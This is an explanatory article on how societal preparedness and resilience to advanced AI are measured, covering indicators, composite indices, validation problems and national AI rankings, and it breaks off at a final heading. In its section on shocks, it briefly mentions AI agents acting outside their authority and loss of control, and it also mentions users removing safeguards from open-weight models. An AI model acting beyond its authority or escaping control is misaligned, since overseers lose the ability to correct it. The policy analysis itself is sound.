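# Measuring how prepared and resilient societies are for advanced AI

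## What readiness, preparedness and resilience mean

Measuring how prepared a society is for advanced AI means finding out how well a country could absorb the attacks, failures and disruption that the most capable AI systems cause or make possible. Governments, auditors, economists and disaster researchers all attempt this, often with methods first developed for floods, epidemics or bank failures. The available figures cover three different things. Readiness is how able a country is to adopt and govern AI. Preparedness is the plans, people, stocks and powers that a country puts in place before a shock so that it can respond. Resilience is a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt. Most national rankings measure readiness, and a country can score well on readiness but still cope badly with a shock.

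Preparedness matters because safeguards built into AI models will sometimes fail, and hospitals, banks and households will then have to deal with the harm. The post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives three reasons why safeguards fail. First, capable models keep getting cheaper to build, so there are more developers to watch. Second, users can bypass or remove safeguards, most easily in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Third, a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them, so developers cannot cleanly remove the harmful use and keep the good one.

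### One hospital, three measurements

In a hypothetical attack on a hospital, criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in its remote-login software and to write emails that fool its staff. On a Friday night, they encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom.

The hospital's country may have fast networks, an AI law and plenty of engineers, and the hospital itself may use AI to read scans. All of this counts towards readiness. *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, from the digital-policy project CADE, describes the best-known readiness ranking as a comparison of how well placed governments are to adopt and govern AI. That comparison is useful, but it does not measure how well the hospital copes when a nurse cannot open a drug chart.

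Preparedness is closer to her problem. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, lists contingency plans, stockpiles, arrangements for coordination and public information, training and field exercises, all of which must be supported by law and budgets. For the hospital this would mean a stock of paper charts, an agreement with its neighbours to take ambulances, and a manager with the authority to divert those ambulances at any hour. An inspector could check all of these before an emergency.

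Resilience is how the hospital does on the night and afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, define societal resilience as how well the systems a society runs on can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" whatever shocks and harms reach them. Their examples for cyberattacks fit the hospital well:

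- To resist, it asks staff for a second proof of identity at login and searches its own systems regularly for weaknesses.
- To absorb, it divides its network into compartments, so that the infected part shuts down while backup systems keep critical work going.
- To recover, it rebuilds the records from copies in storage with no network connection, and pays no ransom.
- To adapt, it reports the attack to a qualified body, and the health system changes its incentives so that other hospitals fix the same weakness.

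The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) defines resilience similarly, but adds that recovery must be timely and efficient. A hospital that takes three months to get its records back has recovered, but too slowly to be called resilient.

Preparedness contributes to resilience but doesn't guarantee it. The agreement with the neighbours helps little if the same attack has shut them too. Bengio and colleagues describe a real case of such dependence. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flight delays continued because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A society has many such dependences, and adding up the preparedness of its separate organisations will miss them.

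The labels on published figures are a poor guide to whether they measure readiness, preparedness or resilience. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 countries and looks at digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. None of those areas is emergency planning. *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina, 2024), a post on the IMF's own blog, describes the same index as based on "readiness" in the four areas, which is the better word. Disaster managers, however, use "readiness" differently. UNDRR defines it as the ability to respond quickly and appropriately when needed.

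### Vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity

Resilience is too broad to measure as a whole, so researchers divide it into parts. The division used most below, from *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), separates vulnerability from two kinds of capacity.

Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm from a given shock. The hospital is vulnerable because it runs ten-year-old software, has everything down to the door locks on one network, and is the only emergency department within an hour's drive. Some sources of vulnerability may look like progress. Gandhi and colleagues suggest treating national reliance on digital services as a sign of vulnerability to cyberattack, whereas the IMF counts digital infrastructure in a country's favour in its index. Both choices make sense because they measure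 different things, but a country that digitises its hospitals could score better on the IMF's index and look more vulnerable on the other measure in the same year.

Coping capacity means the resources and systems that allow response and recovery straight after a shock, such as specialists who can be on site by Saturday morning, spare beds in the next town and a working emergency service. It overlaps with preparedness but also includes resources that nobody planned. The paper charts are there because somebody planned for a network failure, while the spare beds, which also count, may be there only because the winter was mild. UNDRR's *Capacity* (2017) also includes awareness and good management, both in normal times and during a disaster, which are harder to measure than the number of beds.

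Adaptive capacity means the policies and investments that lower the likelihood or severity of harm over the medium and long term. For the hospital, these might include a national programme to train security staff, or purchasing rules that exclude insecure medical devices. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, uses the term more broadly to mean the ability to adjust to potential damage, respond to consequences and take advantage of opportunities. The narrower meaning is easier to assess, since an assessor can look up whether a training programme exists, but a programme can exist for years without making anyone more able to adjust.

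These categories overlap. An overstretched intensive care ward is a vulnerability before the attack and a shortage of coping capacity during it. Gandhi and colleagues considered a cleaner definition of vulnerability, as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but rejected it as too hard to apply. Coping also conflicts with adapting, because coping well means restoring the old system quickly. If the hospital restores exactly the network that the criminals broke into, it has coped but is still vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

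### Indicators, composite indices and predictive validity

People cannot observe coping capacity directly, so they use indicators, which are things they can measure that stand in for it. The share of staff accounts with a second login check is an indicator of how well the hospital resists intruders. Indicators for a whole country are cruder. For example, Gandhi and colleagues propose the number of users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough guide to the supply of cybersecurity professionals. Every indicator depends on an assumption about cause, in this case that a country with many programmers can find people to defend its systems.

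A composite index is one score made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. Scaling puts unlike quantities on a common range. One usual way is to subtract the lowest value observed from each value x and divide by the distance between the lowest and the highest:

scaled value = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

On each indicator, the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 1. Each scaled value is multiplied by a weight that sets how much the indicator counts, and the score is the sum of the results.

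The weights can decide the result. Suppose that hospital A scores 0.90 on login security and 0.25 on its tests of restoring records from backup, while hospital B scores 0.50 and 0.75. With equal weights, A gets 0.575 and B gets 0.625, so B ranks higher. With 70% of the weight on login security, A gets 0.705 and B gets 0.575, so A ranks higher even though neither hospital has changed. Adding up the scores also lets a strength offset a weakness, but A's login security doesn't help its patients once criminals have broken in and the backups fail to load.

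Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the outcome of a later event. To test it, a researcher takes scores given before a shock and checks whether high scorers lost less than low scorers hit by a shock of similar size. If two hundred hospitals received scores in January and an attack hit all of them through a shared supplier in June, the researcher could compare the scores with the number of operations each hospital cancelled. If the high scorers cancelled just as many as the low scorers, the index has no predictive validity for that kind of attack, even if its components look sensible. It might still predict losses from floods, but that would need a separate test, because an index can be valid for one type of event and not for another.

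### Which shocks

Five kinds of AI-related shock matter here, and knowledge about them is very uneven.

Cyberattacks are among the better documented risks from advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human oversight, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it, so any single measurement of cyber resilience will soon be out of date.

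Biological or chemical misuse could do far more harm, and there is far less evidence about it. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a weapon. It is hard to establish how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still hinders a novice.

Fraud and false content already cause harm every day, though Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe that harm is. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses the example of convincing, automated scam emails to show three points at which a society can intervene. Society can make misuse less likely by enforcing laws and improving detection. It can stop attempts from succeeding with better spam filters and a warier public. When a scam does succeed, it can limit the damage, for instance by compensating people who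 lost money.

Unlike the others, sudden job loss has no attacker and no clear starting point. Economists disagree about its likely size. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Finally, AI agents may act outside their authority. Because agents act by themselves, people find it harder to step in before a mistake does harm. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Before the incidents of 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this.

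Some harms are hard to describe as shocks. *Navigating the uncharted*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), names four research priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. Unlike a market crash, which has a clear start, emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over months, and a measure of how fast services recover will not capture it.

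### "Uneven and largely untested"

Bengio and colleagues use that phrase to describe current efforts to build resilience to AI. Those efforts are uneven. Protocols for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, so the hospital at least has something to copy, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage.

There is little concrete evidence that most of the proposed measures work against AI-related harm, and the examples that Bengio and colleagues list come from older dangers that did not involve AI. They cite research on disasters, climate, health and business suggesting that such measures reduce vulnerability and improve recovery. How far the analogy with AI holds surely depends on the measure. Restoring records from a disconnected backup should work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code. The analogy is weaker for fake-video detectors,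 which may have to deal with a new generator every few months. Evidence is thinnest on what happens when AI systems interact with institutions such as finance, education and healthcare, and AISI likewise reports a lack of reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI and what effects it has.

Spending does not fill the gap. Bengio and colleagues put AISI's seed grants for protecting societal systems at no more than £4 million in total, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it covers. Whatever the amount, money is an input, so it shows that somebody is trying but not whether the effort works.

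Some of the missing tests would be easy to run, such as a hospital trying its backups on a weekend, but others would need a disaster. Researchers and officials therefore use substitutes that range roughly from what a country has on paper to what happened when something failed.

| Kind of evidence | What it observes |
|---|---|
| National AI readiness rankings | The laws, infrastructure and skills a country has for adopting and governing AI |
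| Indicator frameworks and candidate indicators | Measurable stand-ins for vulnerability and capacity, threat by threat |
| Comparisons with past disasters | Whether places with higher scores beforehand went on to lose less |
| Surveys | What experts, organisations and the public believe about their own preparedness |
| Stress tests | Whether a bank or another critical service keeps working under a specified severe scenario |
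| Government audits and reviews | Whether an organisation meets stated criteria, on the evidence of documents, tests and interviews |
| Crisis exercises | What officials decide, and where they get stuck, when the crisis is simulated |
| The AI incidents of 2026 | What people and systems did in a real failure that nobody had scheduled |

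## Why resilience is hard to measure before a shock

After a shock, researchers can put resilience into a number. In 2003 the engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues, who were working on earthquakes, proposed adding up the service that a community loses between the shock and its recovery:

loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

Q(t) is the percentage of normal service available at time t. The shock strikes at t₀, and service returns to normal at t₁. The loss is the area between the normal level and Q(t) from t₀ to t₁ on a graph of service against time. Its unit is the percentage-point-day, so a full day at 99% of normal service counts as a loss of one.

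Suppose the same ransomware hits two hospitals. At the first, service falls to 60% and recovers steadily over 10 days. The total loss is the area of a triangle 40 points high and 10 days long, which is ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 percentage-point-days. At the second, service falls to 20% but recovers steadily in 2 days, so the loss is ½ × 80 × 2 = 80. The second hospital lost less than half as much in total, although its service fell twice as far. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2017) describes one view on which vulnerability is the largest loss at any moment, while resilience depends on the loss over the whole period. On that view, the second hospital is both more vulnerable and more resilient.

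Users of the formula have to choose what Q measures, and the choice matters a great deal, because the hospital could have 90% of its computers running and still be treating half its patients. *Measuring social resilience* (Copeland, Comes and colleagues, 2020) recommends counting the service delivered, such as people getting from A to B, over the means of delivering it, such as roads. The formula also treats every lost point alike, though a patient who dies on the first night does not benefit from a quick recovery. And because it stops at "normal", a hospital that reconnects its old, flawed network gets the same result as one that replaces it in the same time.

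Measured resilience also depends on where the community's boundary is drawn, because a single recovery curve for a city can hide differences between neighbourhoods. Copeland and colleagues point out that New Orleans became renowned for its resilience after Hurricane Katrina, while the Lower Ninth Ward, the poor and historically Black neighbourhood that the storm hit hardest, was slow to recover.

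Still, these are problems of bookkeeping. On the Thursday before the attack, there is no curve at all.

### Obstacles that better data would reduce

The most basic obstacle to measuring resilience before a shock is that there is no outcome yet to check the measure against. In *Validating Commonly Used Indicators for Community Resilience Measurement*, Gu, Dillard and colleagues (2023) call resilience a latent variable, one that nobody can observe directly. A failure can reveal it, but in quiet times it is hard to recognise. To find out whether an indicator works, researchers need past shocks with recorded outcomes, and few index developers have used them, even for floods and hurricanes. Gu and colleagues cite a review of community resilience frameworks in which only two had presented a test against external outcomes.

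The same team has since begun to build the missing benchmark. *Selecting longitudinal community outcomes for resilience indicator validation* (Gu, Dillard and colleagues, 2025) examined 995 US counties that each had only one presidential disaster declaration in a seven-year window, from two years before the event to five years after it. It sorted the counties by whether they resisted the shock, recovered from it or failed to recover. From 14 possible outcomes, it selected population, employment, the eviction rate and life expectancy. Other researchers can now check a county's resilience indicators against its outcomes. A similar benchmark looks feasible for ransomware attacks on hospitals, which are common enough to supply cases, but there are no cases of the most severe AI-enabled attacks.

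Because shocks are rare, it is also hard to set the weights in an index. Each weight is a claim about how much an indicator affects the outcome, such as how many fewer days of service a hospital will lose if more staff use a second login check. If an index has 40 indicators and there are records of only 20 comparable attacks, many different sets of weights will fit those records perfectly, with no way to tell from the data which set is right. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for their own framework and add that mapping how the variables depend on one another is just as hard.

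It is hard to tell from one event whether resilience indicators work, as a power cut in Germany shows. In 2005 a snowstorm brought down power lines in the Münsterland region and left as many as 250,000 people without electricity, some of them for six days. Copeland and colleagues looked up common resilience indicators for the two worst-hit districts. Most of the values were close to the national average, but the districts had only 593 and 717 firefighters per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 1,299 for Germany as a whole. Residents had also given very little thought to emergency supplies. An assessor would have expected trouble, but neighbours shared food, candles and batteries, relief organisations handed out warm meals, and nobody died or suffered a major injury.

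Copeland and colleagues conclude that establishing any link between these indicators and resilience would take many incidents of similar length and severity, so the evidence here doesn't show that firefighters are unimportant.

Data also ages. Bakkensen and colleagues describe a widely cited index of US counties, published in 2010, that drew mostly on figures from 2000. That may be tolerable for hurricanes, since the age of a county's population and its number of hospitals change slowly. Data on cyber defences ages much faster, because a survey of how many hospitals have repaired their known software flaws is out of date once attackers have a model that finds new ones. The adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing in a leading AI model and its becoming widely available, therefore limits how old a useful figure can be. Gandhi and colleagues struggled to find up-to-date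 information when they tried their framework on Australia, and they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail below the headline score.

Successful prevention is even harder to record. If a hospital goes a year without a breach, its defences may have worked, or nobody may have tried to attack it. The NIST benchmark has the same gap, because all 995 of its counties had a declared disaster. A county whose levees held so well that no disaster was declared is not in the sample. Logs of a hospital's blocked logins and near misses would recover some of the missing information, but they would not include criminals who considered attacking the hospital and chose another target.

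### Obstacles that more data would not remove

Resilience depends on the type of shock. Suppose that hospital A would lose 200 percentage-point-days to ransomware and 80 to a power cut, while hospital B would lose 80 to ransomware and 200 to a power cut. To say which is more resilient overall, someone must estimate how likely each event is and judge how much each kind of loss matters. Better records could improve the estimates of likelihood, at least for events that recur, but someone would still have to judge which losses matter.

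The usefulness of resources also depends on the scenario. In an example from Copeland and colleagues, trained soldiers can partly make up for a shortage of firefighters when people need evacuating, but firefighters cannot make up for a shortage of medical staff. A count of all rescue personnel would be the same in both emergencies. How well an index performs also depends on which outcome it is tested against. When Bakkensen and colleagues tested five US disaster indices on the same region, four explained property damage as theory predicted, but only three explained deaths.

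No one can write a complete list of scenarios to test. Charles Perrow argued this about high-risk technologies, such as those in modern infrastructure. When a system is complex and its parts depend on each other with little slack, he wrote, people cannot foresee how separate failures will interact. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, applies his argument to AI. Jackson thinks AI agents add to the problem because they behave unpredictably, act fast and enter systems that were already complex. A hospital could rehearse a network failure and a supplier's bankruptcy and still be unprepared for an AI scheduling agent that responds badly when both happen at once.

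This argument is stronger against prediction than against preparation. Some resources help whatever the cause of a failure. For example, a nurse with a paper drug chart can use it without knowing why the screen is blank. But counting such resources doesn't measure how well the hospital would cope with a failure nobody had imagined.

Unlike storms, attackers choose where to strike, so a region's average security score can be misleading. Suppose two regions each have ten hospitals that share a patient records system, and one weak hospital is enough to give an attacker access to it. In the first region, nine hospitals score 0.95 for security and one scores 0.20, for an average of 0.875. In the second, all ten score 0.80. The first region has the higher average, but its records are easier to break into because of the one weak hospital.

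Reporting the lowest score alongside the average would help, but attackers don't always find the weakest point, and it may not give them access to anything they want. They also change their methods in response to defences. Once most hospitals have a second login check, criminals have more reason to come in through a supplier's connection. A weight estimated from last year's attacks would then overstate how much the login check protects hospitals this year. More data on those attacks would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the overstatement.

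Publishing a measure can also make it less reliable. People who know they will be judged by an indicator have a reason to improve it in the easiest way, which may do nothing for the quality it is meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, if assessors counted GitHub users as a proxy for security staff, a government could raise its score by having every student open an account. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Assessing resilience* (2015) includes a researcher's similar warning that measurement leads people to manage what is easy to measure instead of what is important.

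Some indicators would reward harmful policies. Copeland and colleagues cite an index in which a high density of social service centres lowers a neighbourhood's score, because it signals that many residents need help. A mayor could raise the score by closing the centres. Keeping the indicators secret would reduce this gaming, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the score.

### What indicator models use in place of outcomes

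People have built many resilience indices despite these difficulties. In *Community Resilience Assessment Methodology Products*, Gerst, Dillard and colleagues (2025) count 56 frameworks in NIST's inventory, with 3,298 indicators and 7,165 measures. Because there have been so few tests against real shocks, developers have to justify their choices in some other way.

Most developers of resilience frameworks choose indicators by reviewing earlier publications. *A method for assessing and communicating the quality of evidence* (Gerst and Dillard, 2025) objects that these reviews are usually unsystematic and have no established procedure for judging the quality of the evidence they cite. Other developers choose indicators that many frameworks already use, reasoning that these are probably sound. *A Review of Community Resilience Indicators Using a Systems Measurement Framework* (Gerst, Dillard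 and colleagues, 2024) tested this reasoning on a small set of frameworks and found it weak. Frameworks that shared an indicator did not always agree on what it measured. For example, one might use hospital beds to represent the ability to treat the injured, and another to represent general prosperity. Even when frameworks did agree, high-quality evidence did not always support their choice.

Another method derives the weights from correlations among the indicators. *Assessing the relationship between community resilience and health outcomes* describes an index of English local authorities that combines 44 indicators using principal components, a technique that finds the combinations accounting for most of the variation between places. The index has an overall Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as indicators move together, of 0.93, which shows that the indicators are consistent.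 But 44 indicators that all followed local wealth would also be consistent. The weights are calculated without data from any shock, so they can't support a prediction about the effects of a cyberattack. The index is meant for long-term adversity more than for sudden disasters, and its makers left out health outcomes so that they could fairly compare the index with those outcomes.

Scaling adds another arbitrary element. Copeland and colleagues imagine three cities with 5, 10 and 15 hospital beds. On the usual scale, from the lowest value to the highest, they score 0, 0.5 and 1. Then a fourth city with 500 beds joins the comparison:

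| City | Hospital beds | Score among three cities | Score among four cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| C | 15 | 1 | 0.02 |
| D | 500 | – | 1 |

City C drops from the top of the scale almost to the bottom, even though it has lost no beds. A curved scale that flattens out at high values would keep the three small cities' scores distinct, but someone has to choose the curve. Experts could instead set a fixed number of beds that counts as enough, but this could create a false sense of security if standards rise elsewhere.

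It isn't always clear whether an indicator should count for or against a place. Index-makers commonly treat a large elderly population as a weakness, but older residents may have lived through earlier disasters and know what to do. A community of Vietnamese immigrants in New Orleans recovered from Hurricane Katrina remarkably quickly, even though before the storm it had done worse than slower-recovering groups on several indicators, including economic health and communication with outsiders. The researcher who studied its recovery attributed the difference to culture, which the indicators had left out.

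### Finding gaps without a score

Defenders of indicators can accept most of this and reply that officials still have to make decisions in the meantime. In their 2024 review, Gerst and colleagues list planning, funding decisions and tracking the progress of programmes as uses for resilience indicators. None of these requires a perfect theory of resilience. *Measuring and assessing resilience* (Quinlan, Berbés-Blázquez and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes measuring, which aims at a rigorous and repeatable quantity, from assessing, which aims at a better understanding of how a system behaves. Indicators can be useful for assessing resilience even when they fail to measure it.

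In their Australian trial, Gandhi and colleagues did not attempt an overall score, both because they had no agreed ideal to compare Australia with and because many of their sources were rankings, which show only how a country stands relative to others. They still identified specific opportunities for improvement, including stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies, screening of purchases of chemical and biological materials, and government bodies' adherence to good cybersecurity practice.

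This reply works for finding gaps, because identifying a gap takes only one plausible causal story. If a hospital has never tried to restore its records from backup, its managers can act on that fact without assigning it a weight. Spending decisions are harder, because a minister who can fund either vaccines or security staff has to know which would prevent more harm, and that again requires weights and a choice of scenario. Indicators can give her a shortlist and show whether last year's money bought what it was meant to buy. Copeland and colleagues accept indicators as a preliminary screening tool, provided that a proper investigation follows.

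### What would count as a good measure

These obstacles suggest that a measure of resilience should name the shock, set a standard the organisation could fail to meet, and allow someone to check the result later. "The hospital scores 0.74 for cyber resilience" meets none of these conditions, since almost any outcome is compatible with it. A more specific claim would be that if ransomware shuts down every networked system on a Friday night, the emergency department will still treat half its usual number of patients and will be back to normal in four days. If recovery follows a straight line, the predicted loss is ½ × 50 × 4 = 100 percentage-point-days.

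This claim can turn out to be wrong. If the hospital loses 200 patients, the assessor was too optimistic. If fifty hospitals make such predictions, researchers can compare them with outcomes to test their predictive validity, much as researchers used COVID-19 to check earlier preparedness scores. For the comparison to be fair, the assessor has to record the date of the prediction and how the hospital will count patients beforehand, and keep the record where the hospital cannot change it. The prediction also needs an expiry date, because attackers may have better tools by next spring.

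A prediction this specific to ransomware reveals little about an epidemic, so a country would need many such predictions, whereas a ranking gives one number. A hospital might also train for the Friday-night attack and neglect everything else. This form of gaming is less worrying than opening empty GitHub accounts, since the staff would at least have practised treating patients without computers. The assessor can make such gaming harder by changing the day of the attack and the first system to fail without telling anyone.

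## National AI readiness rankings

The publishers of national AI rankings score countries by comparing what they have, such as fast networks, science graduates, AI strategies and research papers, rather than making predictions of this kind. Still, the rankings cover far more countries than most other evidence on the subject, and some governments use them to set targets, so it matters how the publishers calculate the scores and whether any part of them is relevant to resilience.

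### How three publishers score a country

IMF staff built the AI Preparedness Index with data from eight institutions, including the UN, the World Bank and the World Economic Forum. They scaled each indicator from the lowest country to the highest, averaged the results within each of the index's four dimensions, and then averaged the four dimensions into a score from 0 to 1. Some indicators have an obvious connection with AI, such as publications and patents in frontier technologies. Others are less obvious, such as postal reliability, which the IMF includes because it reasons that a good postal service and AI adoption both depend on advanced logistics and skilled workers.

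IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* lists Singapore (0.80), Denmark (0.78) and the United States (0.77) among the highest scorers. The scores are for 2023. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies, including Taiwan, because each had data for less than a quarter of the variables in one dimension.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which it recently rebuilt. The 2024 edition assessed how ready governments were to use AI in public services. *Data Critique*, a page from a UCLA project, describes that edition as having 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars. The newest edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), assesses how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, using 69 indicators for 195 countries. Its six pillars are policy capacity, governance,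 AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The United States ranks first, followed by France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Korea.

Oxford Insights published this edition in December 2025 with incorrect scores and replaced it in January 2026, so anyone citing it should check which version they have. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) is based on the December version, which ranked the Philippines 49th, China sixth and South Korea eighth. In the corrected version, they rank 43rd, eighth and fifth.

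Comparisons with earlier years are even less reliable. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to eighth. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's capabilities and say its true position is probably higher. But the ranking's question, pillars and indicators all changed in the same year, so readers can't tell how much of the rise reflects changes in China.

The third ranking deals with safety more directly. *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from a Beijing research centre directed by Yi Zeng, scores 40 countries on six pillars:

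- The governance environment pillar combines a cybersecurity rating from the International Telecommunication Union with a count of AI safety incidents. More incidents mean a lower score.
- For national institutions, a country needs an AI safety institute or something similar.
- For governance instruments, it needs laws and technical frameworks related to AI safety.
- The research pillar counts papers and patents on AI safety.
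- The participation pillar counts a country's part in ten international meetings and statements, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023.
- The existential safety pillar covers planning for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole. Government strategy makes up 60% of it, and no government had one. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute gave to AI companies, all of them in the US, the UK or China.

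The United States leads with 76.0 out of 100, ahead of the United Kingdom (74.6) and China (72.7).

| Country | IMF score, 2023 data | Oxford Insights rank, 2025 edition | Oxford Insights resilience pillar, out of 100 | Global Index for AI Safety, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.80 | 7th | 76.42 | 65.1 (6th) |
| Denmark | 0.78 | 11th | 90.01 | 19.1 (37th) |
| United States | 0.77 | 1st | 78.28 | 76.0 (1st) |
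| China | 0.63 | 8th | 77.34 | 72.7 (3rd) |
| India | 0.49 | 27th | 59.46 | 27.5 (15th) |

Denmark is an unusual case. It is near the top of the IMF index and has the highest resilience score in the Oxford Insights table, yet only three of the 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety* score lower. Zeng's team found no Danish AI safety institute and no Danish participation in any of the ten meetings and statements. Argentina also took part in none of them, but it ranks 13th with 27.9 points. One difference is that Argentina had set up an Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the team accepts as a national AI safety institution. It seems unlikely that this unit makes Argentina better able than Denmark to keep its hospitals running.

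### What the weights and averages decide

When index-makers give every dimension the same weight, the indicators inside them can still end up with very different weights. The IMF's digital infrastructure dimension has ten indicators. Its regulation dimension has two, if the joint entry for government effectiveness and accountability counts as one. Each dimension supplies a quarter of the score, so the weights work out as follows:

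secure internet servers per million people: ¼ × 1/10 = 2.5%

how well the law adapts to digital business: ¼ × 1/2 = 12.5%

The second figure comes from a survey of perceptions and has five times the weight of the server measure. A country that went from the fewest secure servers per person in the world to the most would raise its score by 0.025, less than the gap between Singapore and the United States.

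IMF staff tested the index's equal weights by recalculating it with principal components, and got equivalent results. So the broad order of countries probably doesn't depend on equal weighting, since rich countries do well on most of the indicators.

The type of average matters too. Suppose that country A scores 0.9 on one dimension and 0.3 on another, while country B scores 0.6 and 0.55. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by two:

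A: (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60

B: (0.6 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.575

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root:

A: √(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.52

B: √(0.6 × 0.55) ≈ 0.57

Country A ranks first when scores are combined with an arithmetic mean, and country B ranks first with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. Which mean is better depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. It often can for adoption, because a company in a country with excellent networks and few AI graduates can hire from abroad, but it often can't in an emergency.

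With a geometric mean, a single zero reduces the whole score to zero. Scaling each indicator from the lowest country to the highest always gives at least one country a zero. Bolivia, for instance, has 0.00 for policy capacity in the Oxford Insights table. Index-makers can avoid this by setting a minimum value above zero, but then they have to choose the minimum.

Weights also affect the order near the top of the Oxford Insights ranking. Denmark ranks eleventh and China eighth, but a plain average of the six pillar scores would put Denmark fifth (80.0) and China twelfth (77.2). China leads Denmark by 19 points on AI infrastructure and 16 on development and diffusion, while Denmark leads on governance, public sector adoption and resilience. If the overall score is a weighted average, the two pillars that favour China must carry more weight than at least some of the three that favour Denmark.

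### Do the rankings agree?

Two recent studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether measures of AI readiness agree. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026) reports average correlations of only 33–47% among seven leading indexes (0.33–0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line). It concludes that the indexes' makers disagree about what readiness is. By contrast, *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, July 2026) finds that five sources converge on one underlying quality, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 and a single component that accounts for about 76% of the variation between countries.

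Part of the contrast comes from quoting different statistics. Alpha depends on how many sources there are as well as on how closely they agree. If k is the number of sources and r their average correlation, then, for scores on a common scale:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With α = 0.93 and k = 5, this gives 0.93 × (1 + 4r) = 5r, so r = 0.93 / 1.28, or about 0.73. As a check, if every pair of the five sources correlated at 0.73, the first component would explain (1 + 4 × 0.73) / 5 = 78% of the variance, close to the reported 76%.

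By the same formula, five indexes with an average correlation of 0.47 would have an alpha of 2.35 / 2.88, or 0.82, which many researchers would call good agreement. The right comparison is therefore 0.73 against 0.47. That gap is still real, and most of it seems to come from the choice of sources.

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), the working-paper version of the Bank's study, shows where the low averages come from. The average correlation of 0.47 covers five indexes: the IMF's, Oxford Insights' 2023 edition, the OECD's broad measure of digitalisation, the news company Tortoise Media's ranking of AI industries, and Stanford University's ranking of AI "vibrancy", which gives research a large role. Adding an index of AI governance and another of responsible AI lowers the average to 0.33. Correlations between pairs vary widely, with 0.93 for the IMF and Oxford Insights, 0.05 for Tortoise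 and the OECD, and −0.44 for responsible AI and Stanford. Even when Levy Yeyati compared only the parts that cover innovation and research, the average was no higher than 0.58.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues start with the IMF and Oxford Insights indexes, which correlate at 0.93, and add the UN's e-government index, the number of broadband subscriptions, and their own composite of Stanford data. These sources overlap heavily, so the study is partly comparing the same data with itself. The IMF index already includes broadband subscriptions and UN figures on online public services and human capital, and the UN's e-government index has components for both of the latter. The researchers acknowledge the overlap and report checks that control for it.

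The choice of countries also affects how closely rankings agree. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues compare about 149 countries at all levels of income, and almost any measure of development will separate Denmark from Chad in a sample that wide. Stanford covers 36 countries and the OECD 44. Those countries are more alike, so small differences in method can reorder them. Levy Yeyati accepts that differences in coverage may explain some of his low correlations. They also affect his examples, such as the spread of 61 places between India's best and worst ranks. The best is fourth in Stanford's list and the worst is 65th in the IMF's, which covers almost five times as many countries.

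Both studies can be right, because indexes of general digital and administrative development agree with one another but much less with indexes of research output, commercial activity or rights. But as with the index of English local authorities, agreement alone wouldn't make the scores valid measures of resilience.

### Investing for the index

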